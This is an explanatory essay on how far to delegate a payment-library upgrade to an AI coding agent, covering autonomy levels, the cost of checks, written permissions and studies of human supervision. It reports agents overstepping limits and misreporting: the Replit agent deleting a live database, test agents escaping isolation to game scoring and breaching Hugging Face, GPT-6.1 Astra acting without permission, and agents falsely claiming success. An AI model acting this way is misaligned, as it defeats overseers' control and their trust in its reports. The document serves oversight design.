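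The Nobles' denial is also limited, since they allow that a machine that reproduced this layered use of chance could become a responsible agent, or an irresponsible one. There would then be no clear distinction between the living and the artificial, and they want governments to regulate research that might produce such a machine by accident.

### A stricter test of responsible autonomy

A December 2026 paper in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* takes a position between these two. RBC-Ukraine's *Хто винен у помилках ШІ* ("Who is to blame for AI's mistakes") describes the paper's proposal, which the researchers call responsible autonomy. Like List, they look for abilities rather than living cells, but they require more abilities than he does. The six components include being able to step back and assess a situation, acting on one's own needs and motives, choosing between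 options, following rules and values, and recognising decisions as one's own. Each comes in degrees, and a person can lose some while keeping others.

The researchers combined the components in a mathematical model with five levels of control over behaviour. The model is based on a theory that they say more than 370 studies have tested, including studies of stroke rehabilitation. From the model they derived a set of tests for AI systems, called ESRA. The tester intervenes in a system's internal processes to see whether it can find alternatives by itself, keep commitments, take account of social norms and distinguish its own goals from outside instructions. The Turing test, by contrast, judges how convincingly a machine imitates a person.

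This is an advantage over watching what an agent does. Suppose two agents both refuse to release the upgrade before Monday. One refuses only because its instructions forbid it. The other has worked out that nobody will be there to deal with failed payments over the weekend. They behave identically until someone removes the instruction, and then only the second still waits. An engineer could run a crude version of this test by editing the instructions, but the researchers also want to intervene inside the model.

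They conclude that no current system has reached responsible autonomy. When they applied their method to two AI safety incidents from 2026, the systems failed at least three of the six criteria. Other people had set the systems' goals and rules, and could change or cancel them. Two incidents are little evidence for a claim about every system, but most agents that firms use also have goals and rules that other people set and can change or cancel. The theory draws on studies of stroke patients, which can show how control over behaviour breaks down in people but not that a machine needs the same components. And if "own needs" means something like hunger or fatigue, the criterion rules machines out by definition.

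### The objection that human goals also come from outside

People also get goals from outside, although the ESRA researchers and Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, who spoke at the Montreal symposium, both count such goals against AI agents. The engineer learned to like tidy code from a teacher, wants to keep her job because she has rent to pay, and is doing the upgrade because her employer assigned it. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, none of her decisions would be her own.

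List gives a good reason not to go that far. A judge who holds someone to a contract doesn't ask whether that person controlled everything that shaped their character. Nobody could meet that standard, so a court that applied it could never hold anyone responsible. The objection succeeds on this point, and a goal's origin can't be what separates the engineer from her agent.

The difference between her and the agent more likely lies in what she can do with the goal now. She can argue that the firm should switch to a cheaper payment provider instead of upgrading, refuse to release on a Saturday, or resign. She can also come to reject her teacher's taste. Her employer can persuade her or dismiss her, but can't change what she cares about by editing a file. The firm can do almost exactly that to its agent by replacing its instructions between runs, and the agent will pursue the new goal without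 having been persuaded.

People's attitudes to manipulation support this distinction. If someone had drugged or hypnotised the engineer into releasing the upgrade, most people would hesitate to call the decision hers, even though she carried it out competently. They would readily call a goal hers if she had learned it as a child and could have given it up since.

The difference is a matter of degree, though. A soldier under orders has less room to revise goals than an engineer, and some agents already object to instructions or decline them. Training also gives a model dispositions that the firm can't remove by changing a prompt, although the developer can alter them with more training. An agent whose goals were harder to change would come closer to the researchers' standard, but the firm would have good reason not to want one. If the engineer learns on Monday morning that the bookkeeper needs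 the old orders left alone, the engineer must be able to make the agent drop its plan to convert them.

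## Choosing how much to delegate and setting the agent's authority

On Friday evening, the engineer has to decide what her agent may do before Monday, when she can overrule it. A single set of permissions for the whole upgrade would be too strict for the search through the code or too loose for the release. It is better for her to decide separately for each subtask by rating it, choosing a level of autonomy, working out whether a check is worthwhile, and writing down what the agent may do.

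### Rating each subtask

The ratings cover what an unnoticed error would cost, whether the firm could undo it, and how easily someone could check the work.

| Subtask | Cost of an unnoticed error | Can the firm undo it? | How easy is it to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find every use of the library | Low, since later tests would expose most gaps | Yes | Easy, by searching again |
| Convert the card charges | High | Yes, until the release | Easy, with the existing tests |
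| Convert the refunds | High | Yes, until the release | Hard, until there is a test for partial refunds |
| Write the missing tests | High, since a wrong test lets wrong code through | Yes, until the release | Only by someone who knows how refunds should work |
| Try the shop with test cards | Moderate | Yes, in the test account | Easy |
| Release the change | High | Only in part | Hard beforehand |
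| Watch the live shop | High for a missed fault, low for a false alarm | Only in part | Easy for failed payments, hard for wrong amounts |

Mistakes in most of the subtasks are serious because they can end up in the live shop. A mistake in the refund code would take up an hour of the engineer's time on Saturday, but on Tuesday it would cost customers money.

The release is harder to undo than it looks, because the two versions of the library store money in different units. The new version stores a €20 order as 2,000, so if the engineer restores the old version after a day, it may read a €20 order from that day as an order for €2,000. She should rehearse the undo on the copy, with a few new orders in it, before she counts the release as even partly reversible.

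### Choosing one of five levels

Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the part that the user plays. In the upgrade, the engineer would do the following:

| Level | Her role | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the upgrade herself, and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of the release notes |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the agent's plan, shares out the work, and can take over any piece |
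| 3 | Consultant | Answers the agent's questions and comments on its plan, but requests changes instead of making them |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires her consent |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log, and can do nothing else except switch the agent off |

To see how the levels differ, suppose refunds on the old orders turn out to need the old library. At level 1, the engineer discovers this herself and might ask the agent how many orders it affects. At level 2, either of them might discover it, and she can take over that part of the code. At level 3, the agent explains the options and asks which she prefers. At level 4, the agent picks one, such as keeping both versions, and at most asks her to confirm. At level 5, it picks one and carries on, and she reads about it in the log.

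Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work, and level 4 to work with many small decisions that do little harm if they go wrong. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They allow for exceptions where the agent can't affect anything outside a closed environment, or where the material is so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

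By these standards, the engineer can be an observer while the agent searches the code and converts the card charges over the weekend, in a copy with no connection to the live shop. She should be a consultant on the refunds, because of the old orders, so that subtask may have to wait until she can answer the agent's questions. They can collaborate on the missing tests. She writes down what the customer should get back in a dozen cases, and the agent turns the list into code. She only needs to be an approver for the test cards, where the agent mainly needs the password to the test account. On Monday morning she carries out the release herself, as the operator, and the agent explains any error messages.

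Afterwards, if the rehearsal went well, the agent can watch the payments and restore the previous version without asking, which would give it a great deal of autonomy in this subtask but very little authority. A false alarm would waste half an hour's work, whereas waiting for her to wake up could mean a night of failed payments.

The user in this scheme can be another AI agent. If the firm wants a person to approve something, it has to specify that.

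### How far autonomy is a design choice

Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and request, would work at each level of autonomy, to show that autonomy can vary independently of capability. The only differences are where the agent stops and how the user can intervene. They conclude that a more autonomous agent isn't simply a better one, and that a strong model is useful at every level. At level 3, for instance, it can help the agent work out which questions are worth the user's time.

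The separation is less clear in practice. A developer can instruct an agent to ask before any consequential action, but the agent then has to recognise which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. A level 4 agent that fails to recognise a consequential action will take it without asking, as a level 5 agent would. A developer can avoid this by having the harness block a fixed list of actions until someone approves them, though the list will only include actions that somebody thought of.

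Their proposed test for an agent's level also depends on capability. The tester first has the agent work alone, then adds approvals, then advice, and so on, until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help that suffices determines the agent's level. A better model would need less help even if nobody had changed its settings, so the test seems to measure how much help the agent needs, not which settings its developer chose. The engineer wants to know how much help the agent needs, though, so she could repeat the firm's thirty past jobs, first leaving the agent alone and then answering its questions, to see whether the number of acceptable results rises from 21 to 25 or stays at 21.

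### Working out whether a check pays

A check pays when it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost of the check < (1 − p) × d × L

A check on the agent's work is worth up to (1 − p) × d × L, where p is the agent's success rate, d is the share of its errors that the check catches, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, the check catches 70% of its errors, and an error that gets through loses $20,000, the check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.7 × $20,000, or $1,400.

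Suppose the shop's engineer costs €50 an hour, and a mistake in the refund code would cost €3,000 to fix after release. She could catch 80% of such mistakes by spending two hours reading the agent's code. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, as it did in the firm's test, this check is worth up to €720 and costs €100. By contrast, if the agent gets its list of files right 90% of the time, and a gap would take an hour to fix once the tests exposed it, even a check that caught every gap would be worth only €5, while ten minutes spent checking would cost about €8.

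She doesn't need to know the exact success rate. From the thirty jobs, she can estimate that it is between 52% and 83%, so the check on the refunds is worth between €408 and €1,152, which is more than it costs even at the low end. The check would stop being worth its cost only if the success rate were above about 96%. The agent would have to complete about 70 similar jobs without a failure before she could be 95% confident of that.

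The estimate of d needs more care because d depends on how attentively someone checks. Feng and colleagues worry that users at level 4 will disengage and approve whatever the agent submits. If the reviewer in the $20,000 example catches only a tenth of the errors, the check is worth $200 instead of $1,400. For a similar reason, they consider a level 4 agent about as risky as a level 5 agent if it needs only a simple click from the user to take the harmful action.

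A second check is also worth less than the first. In the same example, 3% of the jobs would still contain an error after the first review, so a second reviewer who catches 70% of what remains is worth up to $420. That assumes the second reviewer notices different things from the first. If both skim the tests and skip the refund code, the second adds little.

The formula shows whether to check the agent's work. To decide whether to delegate the work at all, the engineer has to compare the total costs. Converting the refunds herself takes an hour and a half, or €75. If her own work fails as often as in the firm's test, 13% of the time, her expected mistakes add €390, for a total of €465. If she delegates, she pays €100 for the check, €180 for the expected mistakes that get past it, and €18 for repairing the ones it catches, or about €300 plus the cost of running the model. So delegating is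 cheaper, even though checking the code takes her longer than writing it would. But if she makes mistakes in less than about 7% of such jobs, she should convert the refunds herself. The firm's test can't show whether she does, because few of the thirty jobs involved payments.

Expected cost is also a poor guide to losses the firm couldn't survive. A 1-in-10,000 chance of losing €2 million has an expected cost of €200, which might not pay for a careful check. A firm of twenty people should still avoid that risk if it can do so easily, and it usually can, by not giving the agent the means to cause such a loss.

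### Writing down the authority

Many firms have no record of what their agents may do. Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten people who govern AI in large organisations and surveyed 370 executives for *Agentic Explainability at Scale*. Some companies had thousands of agents, many of them built by employees with no technical training. Almost all the interviewees said a company must begin with an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. They also wanted a card for each agent that lists its owner, tools and level of autonomy, with evidence that it can access only what it needs. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance services, so they benefit if the problem appears urgent. But the measures are already good practice for employees' accounts.

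Their clearest example is that agents often inherit the access of whoever created them. If a hospital employee who is allowed to see patients' records builds an agent and shares it with a colleague who isn't, the colleague can read the records through the agent. In the shop, an agent that runs under the engineer's login can do everything she can, including releasing changes to the live shop.

For the upgrade, the firm's written authority could fit on one page:

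| | What the firm writes |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account, and every action in the log carries that account's name |
| Permissions | Change the copy of the code; use the test payment account; after the release, read the live payment records and restore the previous version. No other access to the live shop |
| Spending limits | €150 for running the model, and no purchases |
| Consent | The engineer must agree before the agent changes or deletes any order record, keeps both versions of the library, or writes to anyone outside the firm |
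| Stopping and undoing | The engineer and the director can each disable the account by phone. The engineer keeps a backup of the copy from Friday and has rehearsed the undo |
| Owner | The engineer, by name, with the director as deputy when she is away |
| Expiry | Wednesday at 18:00, two days after the release, or as soon as anyone changes the model or its tools |

The permissions and spending limits reduce L, the loss from an error that gets through. If the firm later lets the agent send refunds, a limit of €200 a day would keep the loss over a weekend to a few hundred euros, however badly the agent had misunderstood the code.

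The last row adapts a proposal by Feng and colleagues for "autonomy certificates". An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. The certificate would cover one set of tools and one environment, and the developer would have to renew it after a change to either. The rule about changes is worth copying, although no firm of twenty people will want an outside body to certify its weekend jobs.

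A deputy matters because it gives the agent a second person who can stop it. The people Elsayed and Jones interviewed feared agents that kept giving themselves new tasks when no identifiable person could stop them. One asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?"

### Four cases in which authority failed

A written limit doesn't prevent an agent from using access it still has. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, and it then deleted the app's live database, with records on more than a thousand executives. The agent told him it couldn't restore the data, but he was able to. Replit responded by separating the databases its agent works on from live ones, which protects the live data even when an agent ignores its instructions.

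In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave six agents wide access. The agents ran day and night on isolated machines, and each had an owner, an email account and access to a group chat. They could run any command on their machines and rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

One of the researchers asked an agent she didn't own to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so, after checking with her again, it wiped its own email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner found the email still in the mailbox and had to reinstall the mail software by hand. An agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, and another disclosed a bank account number and a Social Security number, both invented for the test. When asked to monitor a file,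 an agent started two programs with no end condition and reported that it had finished.

The study shows that such failures can happen, but Shapira and colleagues didn't set out to estimate how often. They were trying to cause failures, and the software was at an early stage. The agents also refused some harmful requests, including one to fake the sender of an email. Still, a customer who writes to the shop's agent is in the same position as those researchers. The firm can't assume that an agent will obey only its owner, so it should limit what the agent could do for anyone who asks.

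Shapira and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the fact that their agents could install software and change their own settings, but couldn't reliably recognise when a job was beyond them or when to defer to the owner. The agents needed that ability to work safely at level 4. Without it, they had much more access than they could be trusted to use.

OpenAI gave its agents far less access in July 2026, when it was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*, the agents were supposed to work in an isolated environment and use the network only to install software packages.

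About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (Shivam) reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production systems that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face warned that the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials.

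Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, and Shivam reports that they were trying to get around its automated scoring. Pursuing an ordinary goal, a good score, was enough to lead them into another company's systems. The shop's agent has a similar goal when it tries to make the tests pass, but it is far less likely to do anything comparable because nobody will have removed its safeguards and told it to look for security flaws.

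The delay in noticing is more relevant to a small firm. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion, so a means of stopping the agents was no use during the intrusion. Agents had been leaving one another unauthorised messages since May, which did little harm by comparison but showed that the agents weren't keeping to their limits. If the shop's agent opens a file it has no reason to open, the engineer should suspend its account and find out why, even if no harm was done.

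In the last case, the developer found the problem before releasing the model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after internal tests. The model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. None of the reports mentions harm to anyone outside the company. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that any gain in safety involves a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily than earlier models when a task became difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk that it would act without authorisation.

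OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The cutoff was a safeguard in case the company's efforts to make its models respect limits failed.

An engineer who switches to a new model and keeps every setting the same may therefore get an agent that is better at the work but worse at staying within its limits. She also can't rely on the agent to tell her when it exceeds them, since the Replit agent, the agent that wiped its email setup and GPT-6.1 Astra all gave false reports about their actions or the results. The log has to come from the harness or the payment provider, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

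### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Before any of these incidents, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should always keep some human control over agents. All four worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents later broke into.

Mitchell and colleagues sort systems by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then picks the tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They consider how each increase in control affects fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. More autonomy brings some benefits, mainly in helpfulness and efficiency, but it also increases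 the risks to privacy, security and safety. Below the highest level, developers determine what code the agent can use and can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can do things its developers never foresaw, and might override the limits they set. Mitchell and colleagues reject full autonomy because they find no clear benefit that would justify this risk, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems.

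If, as Mitchell and colleagues define it, an agent is fully autonomous when it can write and run new code, then every coding agent is fully autonomous, including the shop's, even if the engineer approves each command. Feng and colleagues would place an agent supervised that closely near the bottom of their scale. But Mitchell and colleagues also describe full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". By that description, an agent confined to a copy of the shop's software is only semi-autonomous. Their argument is then much more plausible, because it rules out agents that can escape the limits people set but still allows agents that write code.

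They support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. A check like that is worth almost any effort or delay. The computers could only raise the alarm, and people still had to decide whether to launch. So the example supports withholding authority over irreversible actions, but it is little help in deciding how long a machine should work unsupervised on reversible ones.

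Others think people are too cautious. Anthropic concluded from its study of agent autonomy that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them in practice. Anthropic sells such a model, but the view has some independent support. Agents can also be too deferential. Those in *Agents of Chaos* mostly asked for detailed instructions, even though the owner had told one of them to act autonomously, but faulty scheduling software may have been part of the reason. Needless stops also delay work. If the shop's agent stops at nine on Friday evening to ask a question it could have settled itself, and waits for an answer, the firm loses the whole weekend's work.

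How much freedom an agent can handle depends on what happens when it fails. An agent that finishes 99 of 100 unattended jobs is ready for more freedom if it works on a copy of the system, but not if its one failure deletes the real order records. Evidence that users interrupt agents more than they need to is therefore a reason to let agents work longer without asking, but not to give them more access. Mitchell and colleagues mostly object to giving up control, and an engineer who leaves her agent alone in a closed copy all weekend gives up very little of it.

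The remaining disagreement is over whether the copy is really closed. OpenAI's test environment was meant to be isolated, and the agents got out. As models get better at finding security flaws, Mitchell and colleagues' argument on this point gets stronger, and Feng and colleagues' exception for closed environments gets harder to rely on. A firm of twenty can't build a better enclosure than OpenAI, but it can control what is inside. If the engineer fills the copy with invented customers and keeps the live key on another machine, an agent that got out would take neither real customer records nor the key with it.

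## Supervising the work and checking the result

Limits on access keep an agent's mistakes small, but the engineer still has to find out whether it has converted the refunds correctly. She can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch it work and interrupt when something looks wrong, or leave it alone and check the result at the end. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the field's usual terms for the first two. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, and a human "on the loop" monitors and intervenes in exceptional cases. A human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance, which suits the manager of many agents better than an engineer supervising one upgrade.

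### Approving, watching or checking at the end

Suppose the upgrade takes the agent 300 actions, and the engineer has to approve each one. If she spends a minute on each, the approvals take five hours, compared with the eight hours she would need to do the whole upgrade herself. The agent also stops whenever she leaves her desk.

| | Approve each step | Watch and interrupt | Check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
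| Can it prevent an irreversible action? | Yes | Only if she reacts in time | No |
| Can it reveal work the agent left out? | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if she looks for it |
| When must she be there? | At every step | While the agent runs | Afterwards |
| How does it usually fail? | She stops reading the requests | She looks away | She accepts work that looks finished |

A supervisor who approves an agent's actions as it works sees them one at a time. If the agent is changing refund code, each edit may be sensible, and she won't see from the approval requests that it never touched partial refunds. A check at the end can find that gap, but it may miss what the agent did along the way. If the agent read a file of customers' addresses and sent it somewhere, the finished code would look the same.

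Most developers combine these methods. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions.

### How people supervise Claude Code

The largest published study of supervision in practice is Anthropic's, from February 2026. It covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 in Claude Code and on Anthropic's public API, which customers use to build their own agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions and see when users approved, interrupted or answered the agent. The API data covers far more kinds of use, but Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls there, 998,481 of them. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept staff from inspecting it directly.

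Users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was about 45 seconds. Anthropic attributes the pattern to users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

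That is plausible, but the pattern could have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and that new users approve each action partly because the default settings require it. The sample also contained only accounts opened since 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have trusted it more from the start.

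More interruptions don't necessarily mean more safety, because people seem to interrupt mainly to get the work done properly. They most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

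Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled, as judged by Claude.

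On the public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, a job of 300 calls would include two or three irreversible actions on average, though these are probably concentrated in certain kinds of agent.

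Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement, including the 73%, as upper bounds. When its staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. The estimates may also miss some human review, because a customer's staff may check the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The data come from one company's models, nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and Claude couldn't tell real use from tests.

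Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because doing so would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic benefits commercially from fewer interruptions, but there is now better evidence for this view than Anthropic's usage data.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses "approval fatigue" to describe people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported an experiment on this. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding session in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

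Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session, about 17% did, but after 50 or more requests, only about 5%.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so an engineer with a live shop would probably do better. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss than the low average, unless the testers who reached fifty requests were hastier to begin with.

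Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. This is weaker evidence, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% if 97% were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object when they have something substantial to read.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it permits everything in the script.

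*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, warns that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests may be tired or under pressure to deliver, rather than growing more trusting. It also describes an agent that continued by another route after a user refused several of its requests. An engineer who refuses to let her agent delete an order, for example, should also tell it to leave the order unchanged, or it may overwrite the order instead.

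Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions carefully before approving them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. The difference isn't statistically significant. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The answers are self-reported, the sample wasn't meant to be representative, and approving some actions without a close look is sensible in a closed copy. But the results don't support the hope that warning people about the risks will make them read the requests.

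Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve several dangerous types of action without close review. A sensible design would therefore ask for approval rarely and show what each action would change. Before converting the old orders, which requires the engineer's consent, the agent should tell her that 4,210 records will change and show her ten of them before and after.

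### Automation bias

Even a person with only one decision to make and plenty of time can rely too much on a machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. The engineer makes an error of commission if she believes the agent's statement that full and partial refunds share the same code, despite contrary evidence on her screen. She makes an error of omission if the agent's summary leaves out partial refunds and she doesn't think of them.

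Researchers can separate this bias from ordinary mistakes by counting the cases in which someone first gave the right answer and then changed it after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes this as a more precise measure than counting errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they thought well of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them about ten times as likely to make the right decision, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without help.

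The clearest numbers come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

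*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing tasks from their own work. The other studies of that kind did find bias, but their evidence was much weaker. The engineer is probably less prone to the bias than the average participant, because she knows her code and would have to repair the damage, but the radiologists show that expertise doesn't remove it.

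*Trusting the Tool* mentions a remedy that would take her little effort, which is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Her list of a dozen refund cases does this if she writes it before she opens the agent's code. Asking the agent to explain its work is less dependable, because explanations can make people rely on a machine even more, and they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone.

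### When checking is cheaper than doing

Let D be the time a job would take the engineer, C the time she needs to check the agent's version, and r the chance that she rejects it and has to do the job herself. Delegating saves her time if

C + rD < D, or C < (1 − r)D

If she rejects three results in ten, delegating the refund conversion, which would take her an hour and a half, saves time only if she can check it in less than 63 minutes. For the whole eight-hour upgrade, the limit is 5 hours 36 minutes. Reading the refund code carefully takes her two hours, so it would be faster to convert the refunds herself. Delegation came out ahead in the earlier comparison only because her own mistakes also cost money.

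Checking a result tends to take little work when it can be compared with something independent. After the release, the engineer can compare the total refunded in the shop's records with the total in the payment provider's. This one comparison covers every refund that day, and a missing €19.80 will show up as a difference. It takes more work to check whether the agent has missed something in a search. She can confirm in minutes that each of the fourteen files on the agent's list uses the payment library, but she has to repeat the search to be sure there is no fifteenth.

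Software is relatively easy to check. Anthropic points out that people can run code, test it and compare versions before release, whereas in law, medicine or finance, checking may take as much expertise as doing the work. Still, Wu and colleagues found that 38% of the developers they studied had chosen to work without an agent because guiding and correcting it would have taken more effort than doing the task themselves.

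### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Code can pass automated tests and still not be good enough to accept into a project, so checking it takes more than running the tests. METR measured this gap in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems from open-source projects and automated tests judge the fixes. Four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems in three projects. They didn't know which changes came from AI systems and which from people.

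The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% this time, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by that figure. For example, a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the rate of passing the tests. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the AI changes that passed.

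Some rejections concerned style or the project's standards, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't solve the problem at all. METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes by the tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' judgement, though the benchmark's range of task lengths is too narrow for either number to be precise.

Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would have revised the change after comments, so METR doesn't claim that agents can't meet maintainers' standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the comparison, dates from September 2025, and later agents may do considerably better. The shop's engineer can also send work back, but only after reading it. In this comparison, twice as many changes passed the tests as a maintainer would have accepted.

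The 68% acceptance rate also shows how inconsistent review is, since the maintainers turned down nearly a third of changes that other competent people had accepted. An outside programmer who rejects a third of the agent's work may therefore be judging it no more harshly than a colleague's. METR asked the maintainers how long each review took and how long writing the change from scratch would have taken, but it didn't publish a comparison of the two, which would have shown directly how often checking is faster.

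### When output grows faster than review

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. The median change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

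The number of changes across the company rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of 1.5, so the number of changes per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a substantive review, meaning that a person wrote a comment, fell from 39% to 21%. As before, people approved about half of the changes without comment. Automated review grew from 19% of changes to 84%.

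These figures imply that for every 100 changes at the start, 39 received a substantive review and 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310 changes, of which about 65 received a substantive review and 99 had no human review, nine times as many as at the start. The number of reviewers had grown by half, so each was still doing about as many substantive reviews as before.

It isn't clear that this did any harm. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They add that such measures miss hidden defects and code that is becoming hard to maintain. They also can't say exactly how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt it. Their more conservative estimate is 1.46 times. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with unlimited tool budgets. But the strain on reviewers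 depends on the volume of changes, whatever caused it.

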